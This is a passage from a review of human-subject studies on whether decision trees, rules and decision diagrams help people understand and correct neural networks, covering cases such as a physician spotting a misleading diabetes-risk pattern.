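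Editing appears to help a great deal, but the groups were predicting different models. The editors' models followed rules that the editors had written themselves. One editor told the researchers, "I know the rule well because I created it." Editing also made the models less accurate on the data that the original networks had learned from. Average accuracy was 78.9% for the readers' unedited networks, 69.9% after editing with AI help and 59.8% after editing by hand.

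The group that could only read the tree is the relevant one for someone who wants to understand an existing network. The tree raised that group's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points for income and 13.9 for heart disease, but only 0.3 for house prices. Anyone who followed the tree exactly would have given its answer every time, so either many people did not follow it or the tree often differed from the network.

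People may not follow a tree because it conflicts with their prior beliefs. One reader objected that a house with more bedrooms got a low price when "logically it should be high". Chen and colleagues had created such conflicts on purpose by giving all participants background rules from different data than the network's. Familiar names make a tree easier to read, but they also make people more likely to replace its rules with their own expectations.

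### Finding a fault

Those expectations also help people find faults. Bastani and colleagues showed a physician their tree for predicting diabetes risk. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned a low risk to those who had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The physician knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes. A plausible explanation was that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on how to lower their risk.

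The records supported this explanation. In this group, patients who had not visited a doctor before had a higher risk than those who had made one visit. The random forest showed the same pattern, so it was not an artifact of the tree. If a hospital used the forest to decide who needs preventive care, it might withdraw that care from patients who were at lower risk only because they had received it.

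This is a good example of what a readable tree can reveal, but it is a single case without a comparison group. It does not show how often physicians would find such faults, or whether they would find more with a tree than with another kind of explanation. The example also depended on the inputs having names, because a physician can question a rule about nail infections but not one about the activation of an unnamed neuron.

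### Learned features and decision diagrams

Participants in most of these studies worked with familiar inputs, such as a patient's age or a robot's position. None of them used a tree like the one for VGG16, whose tests add up the activations of dozens of neurons. Good results with named inputs do not carry over to such trees, even if the features are given correct names.

*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) includes a small test of rules that explain neural networks controlling robots. Participants used the rules to choose between two angles, or said they were not sure. Their accuracy was above 50%, the level of random guessing, in every case. People who found the rules helpful tended to be more accurate. The paper calls this a minimal experiment and recommends a more rigorous one.

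There is some evidence about how well people can use decision diagrams, but only diagrams written as text. *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* describes an experiment that used ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs) and several other logical forms to explain decisions about highway driving, emergency medicine and a hand game. Participants read each explanation as an indented list and decided, for example, whether a car would speed up. They could have guessed some answers because the situations were partly familiar, so the researchers included agents that behaved badly.

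The subject, the length of the formula and the use of negated phrases such as "not all of" significantly affected how well people understood the explanations. Properties that make a formula easy for a program to analyze, such as decomposability and determinism, had little effect on people. Rules in the usual "or of ands" form were not significantly easier than the other forms. So for short formulas, a form chosen for a program may suit a person about equally well. The researchers dropped two forms because their formulas were so long that people in the pilot studies were unwilling to read them.

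An indented list can show two branches leading into the same node only by repeating everything below that node. The experiment therefore did not test whether readers can use shared nodes in a drawn diagram. Its formulas were also tiny compared with the diagrams of trained networks, such as the 5,900-node SDD for telling the digit 0 from the digit 1.
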